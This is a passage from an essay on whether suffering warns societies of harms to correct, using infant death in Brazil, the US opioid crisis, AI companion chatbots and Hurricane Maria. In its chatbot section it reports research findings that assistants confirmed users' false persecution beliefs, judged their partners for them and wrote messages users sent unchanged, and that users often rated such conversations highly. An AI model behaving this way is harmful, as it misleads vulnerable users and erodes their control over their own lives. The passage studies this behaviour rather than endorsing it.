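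Scheper-Hughes's main example is a neighbour called Lordes. In 1966 Lordes had a healthy newborn and an older baby, Zezinho, who lay starving on cardboard under her hammock. Scheper-Hughes took Zezinho to a nursery, force-fed him and later returned him. He survived and became his mother's favourite, whom she called her arms and legs. When a jealous man murdered him in the 1980s, Lordes was distraught. Yet she said she "didn't suffer very much" over another child, who had died as a baby in less than a day.

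Lordes's memory of 1966 fits the theory rather badly. She was eighteen, living in a hovel without a roof, and had recently thrown out a man who abused her. She recalled it as the only time in her life she had no energy for anything, and said she had wanted both babies to die. That sounds at least as much like depression or hunger as a judgement about which child would live. Sigaud noticed that neglect in the book tended to coincide with a crisis between the mother and her partner or parents, and gave this case as an example.

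Marilyn Nations, an anthropologist who had worked in the neighbouring state of Ceará in the same years, thought Scheper-Hughes had mistaken hidden grief for an absence of grief. *Cumbered Cries* (Nations, Corlis and Feitosa, 2015) analysed 316 interviews about child death. Its findings on grief come from 58 of them, in which 51 women, nearly all of them the children's biological mothers, described losing 103 children under five. Nations recorded most of these accounts between 1979 and 1989, in private in the women's sleeping quarters, often over several sessions. The team interviewed 13 of the women again in 2011.

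Every mother said she had sobbed when she learned of her child's death. Nearly everyone around her then discouraged her from crying. More than half of the mothers had heard that a mother should not attend her own child's funeral. People said that tears would wet the wings of the dead child, now a little angel, and keep it from reaching heaven. A woman who wept openly also risked being thought insane. A doctor told one mother to burn her baby's blankets. She couldn't bring herself to do it, so she put them in a box in the yard and went out every day to smell them and cry. Others kept photographs, birth certificates or a crocheted hat for decades.

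The two sides largely agree on what a visitor would have seen. Scheper-Hughes herself reported that women scolded mothers who cried for an infant, and that her assistant did so during interviews. An observer could therefore learn very little about what a mother felt from her dry eyes or her absence from the burial. Maya Mayblin, an anthropologist who commented on the paper, thought that Scheper-Hughes had clearly misread the funerals, but doubted that this discredited her whole argument.

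That seems right. A woman who had felt little at a baby's death would have had less to say over several sessions, and might not have admitted how little she felt. But a mother may also grieve for a child after she had stopped seeking treatment for it, so grief does not rule out neglect. Nations and colleagues themselves cite a study of 127 infant deaths in Ceará in which 27 mothers said that the baby was doomed and refused hospital care. Refusing may have been sensible, because the interviews also describe hospitals that shut mothers out of the ward and would not release the bodies. Still, the study makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that a community-wide tendency to neglect "never existed". The interviews also cannot settle what happened among sugar workers in Pernambuco, because they came from Ceará, where people mostly raised cattle and grew cashews and fruit.

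Grief was probably common on the Alto, and Scheper-Hughes probably mistook some of it for indifference. Nobody knows how many mothers felt little grief. If many did, then when deaths are frequent enough, people can fail to feel even one in their own family as a loss. If most cried in private, they felt the loss fully but bore it largely alone.

### What the deaths could be traded for

Processions carried the dead children through the streets in open coffins so that everybody could see them. Officials knew less about these deaths. In Ceará a birth certificate cost about 40 dollars, and parents needed it to get a death certificate, which cost another 25, so poor families often registered neither the birth nor the death.

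Many of the bereaved also had a fair idea of the cause. In an earlier study by Nations, 38 per cent of mothers in Ceará blamed disease for their child's death, but nearly half blamed institutions: 24 per cent blamed poor medical care, 14 per cent political and economic conditions, and 7.5 per cent a lack of public health services. Many were also short of food. In Pacatuba, one of the places where Nations worked, about a third of the population was chronically malnourished around 1980.

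They had very little leverage. Some could vote, but they needed favours from local politicians too urgently to use the vote for much else. One mother described the system to Nations and colleagues as "trading my vote for my baby's death certificate". Scheper-Hughes had met a mayor who boasted of keeping his promise to give registered voters free baby coffins. In his town, a politician could apparently do well enough by helping to bury the victims of hunger, whereas the critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* had in mind a politician who wins by promising to end it.

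### As fewer children died

Infant mortality in the Northeast fell from 97.1 per 1,000 births in 1980 to 23 in 2010. In the state of Ceará, it fell from 111.5 in the 1980s to 16.6 by 2013. Health workers there began visiting poor homes and teaching mothers to mix rehydration fluid themselves. The 1988 constitution made health care a right, and Brazil then built a national health service. In 2003 it launched Bolsa Família, which pays poor households monthly if they meet conditions on health and education. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, the programme reached about half of the families below the poverty line in 2004 and nearly all of them by 2019. Rasella, Aquino and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of a conditional cash transfer programme on childhood mortality*, concluded that such payments, combined with good primary care, can greatly reduce child deaths, especially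 from causes linked to poverty.

Nations and colleagues count the fall in infant deaths as evidence against Scheper-Hughes. Deaths fell by three-quarters, yet they know of no campaign in those years to change how mothers in the region felt about their babies. This suggests that neglect was not the main obstacle to survival. But Scheper-Hughes had never said it was, and had named extreme poverty and exploitative wage labour as the greatest threats to children's survival. Her theory also implies that mothers will become attached sooner once babies are likely to live, so both sides would expect better food and medicine to reduce mortality.

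In *No More Angel-Babies on the Alto*, Scheper-Hughes (2013) remembered the hillside where she had arrived almost fifty years earlier. It had no water, electricity or sanitation, and premature death was an everyday occurrence. She saw starving children there from 1964, 39 years before Bolsa Família began. Nations and the scholars who commented on her paper credit the improvement to democracy, public health programmes and rising incomes. None of them describes nervous patients or grieving mothers forcing the change, although these patients' and mothers' votes probably counted for more after military rule ended.

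## The American opioid crisis: pain relieved while deaths rose

The tranquillisers that people in Northeast Brazil took for nerves calmed some effects of hunger but did not provide food. Opioids, the family of drugs that includes morphine, oxycodone, heroin and fentanyl, are much better at their medical purpose, which is to relieve severe pain quickly. In the late 1990s American doctors began to prescribe them far more freely, for bad backs and arthritis as well as for cancer and surgery. By 2021 overdoses, most of them involving opioids, were killing more than 100,000 Americans a year. People felt pain and lost friends and relatives throughout, yet deaths took more than twenty years to start falling substantially.

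### Pain and the nerve signal behind it

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of actual or threatened damage to the body, and pain is the unpleasant experience that usually follows. When a woman burns her hand, the heat activates nerve cells called nociceptors, which send signals to the brain through other cells in the spinal cord. Some brain regions process the location of the burn and the strength of the sensation, while others process how much it bothers her. The brainstem also sends signals back down the spinal cord that can strengthen or weaken the incoming ones. Nociception and pain can therefore each occur without the other. A soldier may not notice a wound until the fighting stops, and a man who has lost a leg may feel pain in the missing foot.

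Opioids attach to the same receptors as endorphins, the body's own painkillers. In the spinal cord, this makes incoming nerve cells release less of their chemical messenger and makes the next cells harder to excite, so a weaker signal reaches the brain. In the brainstem, opioids boost the signals that suppress pain. They also reduce distress, and patients on morphine sometimes report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Opioids literally dampen the pain signal, but they do not repair its cause, such as a worn joint. They are very helpful after an operation, because the surgeon already knows about the wound and it will heal anyway.

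With regular use over weeks, the receptors respond less and the cells compensate for being constantly suppressed. This produces tolerance, in which the same dose relieves less pain and the patient needs more. Opioids also act on the brainstem cells that drive breathing, and they kill mainly by stopping it. Tolerance to this effect tends to develop more slowly than tolerance to the pain relief, so the margin of safety can shrink as the dose rises. Tolerance fades when someone stops taking opioids, so a dose they used to survive can kill them. This is one reason the weeks after release from prison are especially dangerous.

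Long-term opioid use can also make the nervous system more sensitive to pain, a condition called opioid-induced hyperalgesia. Researchers have produced it in animals, and people on long-term methadone, itself an opioid, usually can't keep a hand in ice water as long as other people. Doctors disagree about how often hyperalgesia affects ordinary pain patients. A patient can hardly tell it from tolerance, withdrawal or a worsening back, because all of them involve pain that another dose eases for a while. A patient with hyperalgesia may therefore respond to real pain by taking more of the drug that is causing it.

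### A score for pain

In the mid-1990s the American Pain Society, a professional body, began campaigning for hospitals to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign", alongside temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure. The health service for military veterans adopted the idea at the end of the decade. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, began requiring them to assess every patient's pain. Typically a nurse asked patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10 and wrote down the answer.

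The campaigners had good reasons for wanting pain scored. Doctors had left many patients in needless pain, including people who were dying. No blood test shows how much somebody hurts, so requiring a score meant that hospitals had to ask patients and take their answers seriously.

It also turned pain into a figure that managers could judge staff on. A pill might lower a pain score from 8 to 4 within an hour, whereas physiotherapy takes weeks, and the chart didn't record whether the patient would be dependent on the pill a year later. This fits Christiano's distinction between goals that can be measured quickly and goals that can't, except that in his stories the figures eventually become false, and here they were mostly true. Patients said that their pain had eased because it had. Pain was a hard-floor outcome, but once it became a metric, it misled people even though no one had to falsify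 it.

Manufacturers also encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. In 1996 Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, and its sales staff told doctors that the drug carried less risk of addiction than other opioids. Purdue also helped pay for the Joint Commission's educational programmes on pain. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate and three executives pleaded guilty to federal charges over the marketing of OxyContin and agreed to pay about $635 million.

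Patient satisfaction surveys also gave hospitals a financial reason to relieve pain. A federal survey asked discharged patients how well staff had controlled their pain. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, published each hospital's results from 2008, and from October 2012 it based a small part of its payments to hospitals on them. Many doctors complained that they would lose money by refusing opioids.

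The dates don't support blaming the surveys for much of the rise. Opioid prescribing peaked in 2012, at roughly 255 million prescriptions, so the payment rule came too late to explain it. Published results and hospitals' own surveys could have contributed earlier, but prescribing was already growing quickly before the Joint Commission's rules. Marketing, and a sincere but mistaken belief that pain patients rarely became addicted, probably contributed more. In 2016 Medicare decided to stop counting the pain questions towards payment, which removed the incentive, but prescribing had already been falling for four years.

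### Deaths in middle age

Deaths from causes other than overdoses were also becoming more common. In *Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife among white non-Hispanic Americans*, the Princeton economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton (2015) calculated yearly death rates from all causes at ages 45 to 54. They compared white Americans with Hispanic and Black Americans and with people in six other rich countries. They also used health surveys that asked people about pain, mood and everyday tasks.

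From 1978 to 1998, mortality among middle-aged white Americans fell by about 2 per cent a year, as it did in the other countries. After 1998 it kept falling in those countries but rose by half a per cent a year among white Americans. By 2013 it had reached 415 deaths per 100,000, 34 more than in 1999. Over the same period, mortality among Black Americans of the same age fell by more than 200 per 100,000, but at 582 it was still much higher.

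Case and Deaton estimated that about 96,000 fewer people would have died by 2013 if the white death rate had stayed at its 1998 level, and 488,500 fewer if it had kept falling at its earlier pace. Princeton University's *Quiet 'epidemic' of drugs, alcohol and suicide* used the larger number in its headline, which said that the epidemic had killed half a million people. But only one-fifth of those deaths came from a rise in the death rate; the rest would have been avoided if the rate had kept falling. Families mourned these people, but no family could tell from its own loss that such deaths should have become rarer by 2013.

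Three causes account for the reversal. Deaths from drug and alcohol poisoning rose by 22 per 100,000, nearly quadrupling, while suicides rose by 9.5 and deaths from chronic liver disease by 5. Together these slightly exceed the overall increase, because deaths from other causes fell a little. The death rate rose most among people with no education beyond high school, by 134 per 100,000, while it fell by 57 among people with a bachelor's degree. Opioids were a large part of the change but do not explain all of it, and the poisoning figures include alcohol and other drugs.

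The surveys also showed that pain had become more common. By 2011–2013 one in three white Americans aged 45 to 54 had chronic joint pain, up 2.6 percentage points since the early 2000s, and the share unable to work had doubled since the late 1990s. Case and Deaton could not establish whether the rise in pain or the rise in opioid use came first, and thought pain might have been even more common without the drugs. More people reported pain even as opioid use rose, but their reports did not identify its cause.

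### Why the rise needed a table

Researchers had already noticed that overdoses and suicides were increasing in middle age, but not that these deaths were numerous enough to raise mortality from all causes. Case and Deaton noted that the rise did not appear in the regular reports of the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), perhaps because finding it meant splitting the deaths by both age and race.

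Ordinary people had much less chance of noticing, since someone who knew a hundred white Americans in this age group would have lost about one extra acquaintance every 29 years. The deaths also looked unrelated. One family lost a cousin to liver disease, another a father to suicide and a third a daughter to pills. To see a single trend, someone had to group these deaths together and compare the total with France or Sweden. Case and Deaton contrasted this with AIDS, which killed a similar number of Americans but whose scale was far better known to the public. AIDS was a new disease with one name, and many patients organised.

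The table was also open to dispute. Gelman and Auerbach (2015) pointed out in *Age-aggregation bias in mortality trends* that as the baby boomers moved through the 45–54 age group, its average age rose from 49.3 to 49.7. Death rates climb steeply with age, so even this small rise would have increased the group's mortality if death rates at each age had stayed the same. It explained about half of the increase in mortality since 1999 and all of it since 2005. After adjustment for age, mortality rose until 2005 and then stayed level. It rose over the whole period for women, especially in the South, but for men it almost returned to its 1999 level.

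Deaton replied that mortality had still risen between 1999 and 2013 after adjustment for age. Gelman had initially found no overall change because he was counting from 1989, and the death rate had fallen in the 1990s before it rose. Both were right about the years they had chosen, but the death rate had not climbed steadily for fifteen years. Gelman and Auerbach accepted the comparison with other countries, where the gap was about four times as large as the bias. A 0.4-year shift in average age also cannot explain why poisonings nearly quadrupled, and Case and Deaton had found similar increases in deaths from the three causes combined in every five-year age group from 30–34 to 60–64.

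Case and Deaton (2017) extended the work and found that the overall increase had continued to 2015. Among white Americans, mortality was rising for men and women without a college degree across most of working life, while it was falling for graduates. The focus on white Americans fits recent data less well. According to *Qualitative evidence for the determinants of deaths of despair*, a 2026 review, deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide are now more common among Black Americans than white Americans, and most common among Native Americans and Alaska Natives.

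### Tens of millions of bereaved people

By the 2020s overdose deaths were so common that a large share of Americans had known someone who died of one. *An Overlooked Emergency* (Athey, Kilmer and Cerel, 2024) reports a survey of more than 2,000 adults by RAND, a policy research organisation, in which 42 per cent said they had. Axios' *America's drug overdose crisis has profound ripple effects* (2024) puts the number at more than 125 million people. That seems too high for adults alone, since 42 per cent of the 258 million adults in the 2020 census is about 108 million.

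*Experience of Personal Loss Due to Drug Overdose Among US Adults* (Kennedy-Hendricks, Ettman and colleagues, 2024) found a lower figure. In its survey of 2,326 adults in spring 2023, 32 per cent had lost someone to an overdose. Nineteen per cent had lost a relative or close friend, and 17 per cent an acquaintance. Neither survey is exact, because fewer than a third of those invited to the 2023 survey took part, and some respondents in both may not have known how an acquaintance died. Even the lower estimate means more than 80 million people.

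Both surveys asked about deaths at any time in the past, so they don't show how many people had been bereaved by 2005, when a correction would have saved the most lives. The number was far smaller then. According to *Study protocol for a randomized trial examining a peer grief support approach*, more than 1.1 million Americans have died of overdoses since 2000, and more than a quarter of those deaths came in the three years from 2021 to 2023. For much of the crisis, then, bereavement was still becoming widespread. This explains part of the delay, but it also makes bereavement a late warning, because knowing someone who died becomes common only after a great many people have died.

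Bereavement also prompted less action than one might expect from the number of mourners. In the survey by Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues, people who knew someone who had died had 37 per cent higher odds of calling addiction a very or extremely important priority. Among those who had lost a relative or close friend, the link was slightly weaker and could have been due to chance. The estimates are too imprecise to show that people who had lost someone close cared less about policy, but they provide no evidence that those with the worst losses were the most determined to change it.

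Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues suggest that shame might be the reason. Relatives of someone who died of an overdose often share in the stigma, and some try to escape it by avoiding the subject. Alison Athey, who led the RAND study and treats patients in Baltimore, gives examples in RAND's *42% of Americans Know Someone Who Died of Overdose* (2025). People have told mourners that the dead person's life had no value, or that bad parenting caused the death. Many mourners keep quiet because they have heard such things or expect to. As in Ceará, grieving in private made it harder for families to pool their experiences, since a bereaved family could live near several others and not know it.

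Stigma also distorts judgments about who is responsible. If people blame an overdose on the person who took the drug, or on that person's parents, they don't need to ask who made the drug, who prescribed it or who failed to offer treatment. Hungry people diagnosed with nerves were in much the same position.

People who use drugs can see so many deaths that they stop marking them. In *I don't go to funerals anymore*, Schlosser and Hoffer (2022) interviewed 30 people in the Midwest who injected opioids. The interviewees described overdose death as ever-present in their social worlds. They were the people most likely to know that the drug supply had become more dangerous, and among those officials were least likely to consult.

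The critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* relied on votes to end a famine, and people bereaved by the opioid crisis could vote too. Democrats, Republicans and independents had lost people at similar rates, and more than 60 per cent of each group thought addiction was an important issue. A politician could easily campaign against overdoses, but so could every opponent, and voters disagreed about remedies such as wider access to methadone. Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues cite research on the 2018 midterm elections that found no link between how serious people thought overdoses were in their area and how they voted. Hunger might be different, because almost everyone agrees that hungry people need food.

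Poorer people were also more likely to know someone who had died. Half of the people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, did, compared with 26 per cent of people in households earning at least 100,000 dollars a year. Many people with money and influence had therefore lost someone they knew.

### A quarter of a century to the peak

If the correction lag starts with the growth of prescribing in the late 1990s, its first stage lasted about fifteen years, until prescriptions peaked in 2012. Families and doctors had many warnings then besides the deaths. Case and Deaton quote a CDC estimate that for every death from prescription painkillers in 2008, there were 10 admissions for treatment, 32 visits to emergency departments and 130 people who abused or were dependent on the drugs.

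The legal response overlapped with this stage and outlasted it. West Virginia sued Purdue in 2001 and settled for 10 million dollars in 2004. Purdue went on selling OxyContin after the guilty pleas of 2007. Thousands of counties, cities and tribes eventually sued manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies, and from 2017 a federal judge in Ohio handled most of the cases together. Johnson & Johnson and three large distributors settled for 26 billion dollars in 2022. A bankruptcy court approved Purdue's own settlement, of about 7.4 billion dollars, only in November 2025, after the Supreme Court had struck down an earlier version. In these cases, lawyers attributed the harm to the companies by obtaining internal documents that showed what the companies had known, which no patient or mourner could have found out alone.

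By then, prescription pills were no longer the main killer. Fortune (2026) describes how deaths from painkillers gave way to a wave of deaths from heroin and then another from illicit fentanyl. According to Case and Deaton, tighter controls on prescribing had pushed some people towards heroin. The United States had identified the first cause and acted on it, but deaths kept rising because people who were already dependent found another supply. The settlements could compensate communities and pay for treatment, but they could not remove fentanyl from the illicit market.

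Overdose deaths peaked at 112,418 in the twelve months to summer 2023, according to OPB's *U.S. street drug deaths keep dropping* (2026). CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) estimates 69,973 deaths in 2025, almost 14 per cent fewer than the year before. The CDC puts the number for the twelve months to March 2026 at 67,798, which is 40 per cent below the peak but still about four times the number in 1999.

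The decline in overdose deaths supports the view that a society with courts, elections and a working public health service can eventually correct a harm of this kind. It is less clear that the bereaved brought the decline about. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports that the CDC credits wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, along with more treatment and changes in the illicit drug supply, but has not measured how much each contributed. Public pressure could have helped expand access to naloxone and treatment, but drug dealers control the illicit supply.

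The fall is also uneven. Deaths rose in 430 counties in the year to March 2026, and in 2025 they rose by at least 10 per cent in New Mexico, Arizona and Colorado. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations*, describe a shift in the western states from counterfeit pills to fentanyl powder, which is usually stronger. Among people in addiction treatment there, the concentration of fentanyl in urine fell by 59 per cent between early 2023 and the summer of 2024. By the summer of 2026 it had more than tripled, to about one and a half times its early 2023 level.

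## Chatbots that comfort the lonely and the bereaved

A mourner who keeps quiet about an overdose death for fear of blame can now talk to a chatbot at any hour, for as long as she likes, and get patient, sympathetic replies. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a future in which necessities have become scarce but people have cheap comforts like this, along with pleasant drugs.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss AI companionship under milder conditions. Few people can get limitless affection and patience from other people, but AI systems can readily supply both, so the researchers picture AI companions taking over many of the roles of advisers, romantic partners and therapists. They call this outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself".

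Whether it is bad for chatbots to comfort lonely people depends partly on what loneliness does. Psychologists often define loneliness as the painful gap between the company people have and the company they want. They think it makes people want to seek others, much as hunger makes them want to eat. If a chatbot makes someone less lonely, it may have supplied some of the missing company, or it may have dampened the urge to seek others while leaving the person just as isolated.

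### Fifteen minutes with an AI companion

The best-known evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, the researchers paid people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after a conversation with either the companion or the stranger. It did not change significantly after YouTube, and it rose by about 5 points among people who did nothing. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the companion and 46 to a stranger. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a question about the procedure, but the results held with those people included.

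*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports another experiment, in which 314 people completed a week of talking to a companion for 15 minutes every day. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. But they began their sessions about as lonely, on average, as a control group of 362 people who only filled in a daily survey, so most of the relief seems to have worn off by the next day. The abstract of a later version of the paper describes the effect as "momentary reductions".

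The relief seems to come from more than distraction. In a third experiment, with 1,381 people, the companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while an assistant that offered help without emotion reduced it by 2.1. People felt much more "heard" by the companion, which accounted for most of its advantage.

Momentary relief is still worth having. A meal also relieves hunger for only a few hours, but it gives the body energy. Researchers have to follow people for longer to find out whether talking with a chatbot gives them a comparable benefit beyond the relief itself.

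### Pleasant conversations and lonelier people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 participants, run by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Over the four weeks, participants became very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays, rather than the chatbot, could explain both changes.

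People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person started on these measures. However, participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month might well talk for longer. The evidence on the type of conversation is firmer because the researchers assigned it at random. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those assigned open-ended ones.

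CRÉDOC, a French research centre, found that 40 per cent of people who used AI for emotional or social purposes felt always or often alone, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else. Hedrih (2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that chatbots may then make them lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links companionship on the app Character.AI to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being, but only 439 of its original 1,182 participants answered the second survey about a year later.

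The largest trial avoids this difficulty by assigning people to groups at random. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to AI nevertheless enjoyed the conversations.

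This is almost the opposite of dampening, because the participants felt more distress and reported it. The difficulty was identifying the cause. Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot each evening and feels lonelier by the end of the month has little reason to connect the two. The researchers could connect them only because they had a control group.

Giving up AI had roughly the reverse effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. Most had used it mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said they had asked other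 people for help instead. Participants knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have influenced their answers.

Other trials did not find that chatbots reduced loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or relationships. In a trial at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted another student became less lonely. Sam improved students' moods and expressed more empathy than the human partners, but the students showed it less empathy in return.

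In *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, Petrova (2026) reports that a third of the students who had texted a person exchanged contact details to stay in touch. Texting a person may lead to further contact, such as an invitation to a party, which the chatbot Sam could not offer. But the human pairs had also met briefly in person first, and the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

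A more attentive chatbot would not necessarily do better. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make five versions, ranging from one that sounded cold and formal to one that sounded warm and eager for friendship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over that time, users became sadder when their conversations ended, especially in the last week, and felt less understood. The conversations gave them no discernible psychological or social benefit.

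Chatbots seem to relieve loneliness for an hour or so, but there is little evidence that they reduce it over weeks, and some evidence that they increase it. Most participants in these studies were not severely lonely, and the French participants talked to AI because researchers had asked them to. An isolated person who seeks out a chatbot companion might benefit more.

### Chatbots that imitate the dead

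Replika, one of the most popular companion apps, grew out of a chatbot that its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, built in 2016 from the text messages of her dead friend Roman Mazurenko. To imitate a dead person, developers now usually give a general language model the person's messages and life story, either in its instructions or through further training. The model then generates replies in a similar style, and other software can imitate the person's voice from recordings. When the records contain no answer to a question, the model invents a plausible one, so a chatbot based on a woman's mother may express opinions that her mother never held.

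Some users say chatbots have given them great comfort. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, used the chatbot service Project December in 2020 to simulate his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. He told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that he knew he was talking to software but that it had still helped him with his grief. In 2023 Xygkou and colleagues published interviews with ten mourners who used chatbots. Some simulated the person who had died, while others wanted a listener, a friend or an emotional coach.

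Many grief therapists think that mourners can keep a healthy bond with the dead, and some ask clients to imagine the dead person in an empty chair and speak to them. Talking to a chatbot that imitates the dead person might help in a similar way. But some mourners still yearn intensely for the dead person after a year or more, which psychiatrists call prolonged grief disorder. A chatbot that always answers could make it harder for them to accept the death, and they could suffer a second loss if the company closed the service.

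There is much less evidence on grief than on loneliness, and it consists mainly of personal accounts, small sets of interviews and clinical opinion. Nobody seems to have run a large randomised trial comparing mourners who use such a chatbot with mourners who don't, and the loneliness trials did not single out bereaved people. We therefore don't know whether these chatbots generally shorten grief, prolong it or make no difference.

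A mourner who talks to a replica usually knows that the person is dead. Whether comforting her removes a warning depends on how the person died. If a widow's husband died at 95, his death may not point to any problem that could be corrected, in which case comforting her would hide nothing. But a mother whose son died from fentanyl might want to campaign for better treatment. If she spent her evenings with a replica of him instead of with other bereaved parents, she could grieve just as deeply but be less likely to learn how many families had lost someone the same way.

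### Harmful conversations that users rated highly

People also take their troubles to general-purpose assistants. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that such conversations might weaken people's grasp of reality or their control over their own lives. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

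One AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for three dangers: that the assistant might encourage a false belief, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions and actions. In one severe pattern, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them, and the assistant told them they were right. In others, it called a user's partner toxic or wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word. More than 95 per cent of the ratings the researchers checked were within one level of human ratings.

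Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, encouragement of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service handling 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software. These figures measure potential for harm, but the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it in only 0.048 per cent of conversations. They could easily have missed cases because they saw each conversation in isolation.

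Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, to see what users thought at the time. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than average. This was also true where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, because they did not recognise it as false. Ratings were well below average where the assistant had influenced users to act against their own values. Users could recognise this harm, and many said they regretted what they had done.

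The people who rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Still, these results suggest a danger other than sedation. If a woman tells an assistant that she is miserable, it might confidently give her a wrong explanation, such as that her colleagues are conspiring against her. She would feel as bad as before but be wrong about the cause, like the hungry Brazilians who were diagnosed with nerves.

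The study also shows how AI companies could combine evidence of distress from many private conversations. About one conversation in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and people described crises including bereavement, abuse and financial collapse. A sudden increase in such conversations could reveal spreading hardship before any official survey did, but users would learn of it only if the company told them.

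### Relief and dampening

Relieving loneliness and grief is good even if nothing else improves, and nobody has a duty to stay miserable so that society can treat their misery as a warning. Fang and colleagues cite research that links chronic loneliness to a nearly 30 per cent higher risk of death. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student trial, thinks AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as some elderly adults. Osmonbekov describes a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older people talked to a chatbot and loneliness declined. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger said that this could not replace human relationships, "but it's not nothing".

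The same conversation can be relief for one person and dampening for another, depending on what they would otherwise have done. A chatbot that cheers up a housebound man with no prospect of visitors takes nothing away from him, but a student who talks to one instead of texting a classmate may lose a friend. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to follow lonely people for a year or more and check whether those with a chatbot companion continued to seek company, know what was wrong and complain about causes such as a cancelled bus route. The trials described here measured loneliness and often time with other people, but not whether comforted people became less likely to protest or vote.

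No study has yet shown a chatbot masking hunger or physical pain. Hunger would probably be very hard to mask with conversation, since the Minnesota volunteers could not trick their appetites for long. It is easier to distract people from pain, and doctors have used virtual reality to help burn patients through dressing changes. In the French survey, 17 per cent of people with four or five complaints from a list that included back pain and headaches used AI for emotional support, compared with 6 per cent of people with none. But the people with complaints were still aware enough of their symptoms to report them.

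In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, drugs would therefore have to be the main means of suppressing hunger and pain. Opioids and appetite suppressants already come much closer to doing this than any chatbot does.

Nobody would have to plan such engineered contentment. Companies train AI models partly on what users like in the short term, which could favour comforting answers over useful ones. Kirk and colleagues examined 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones did more to build a relationship with the user. But they also found that this warmth loses much of its appeal within a month, and the French participants were more depressed than the control group at the end of their month. On this evidence, current chatbots would be poor at keeping people content, and a government with that aim would do better to hand out money, as the Gulf states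 do. But companies have a commercial reason to make the appeal last longer, so later models may be better at it.

For now, the more plausible threat to the rejoinder is that people will see less of each other, as they did in the French trial. If food later became scarce, people who had spent years confiding mainly in AI would feel as hungry as anyone else, but with fewer friends, they would be less likely to learn that others were hungry too.

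## Hurricane Maria: deaths that families knew of and the official count missed

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico, a United States territory of about 3.3 million people, on 20 September 2017. It wrecked the electricity grid, and in the following months people died because their breathing machines had stopped, their dialysis clinic had closed or no ambulance came. Their families usually had a good idea of what had killed them. But the official toll reached 64 in December 2017 and stayed there until August 2018, when the government accepted an estimate of 2,975.

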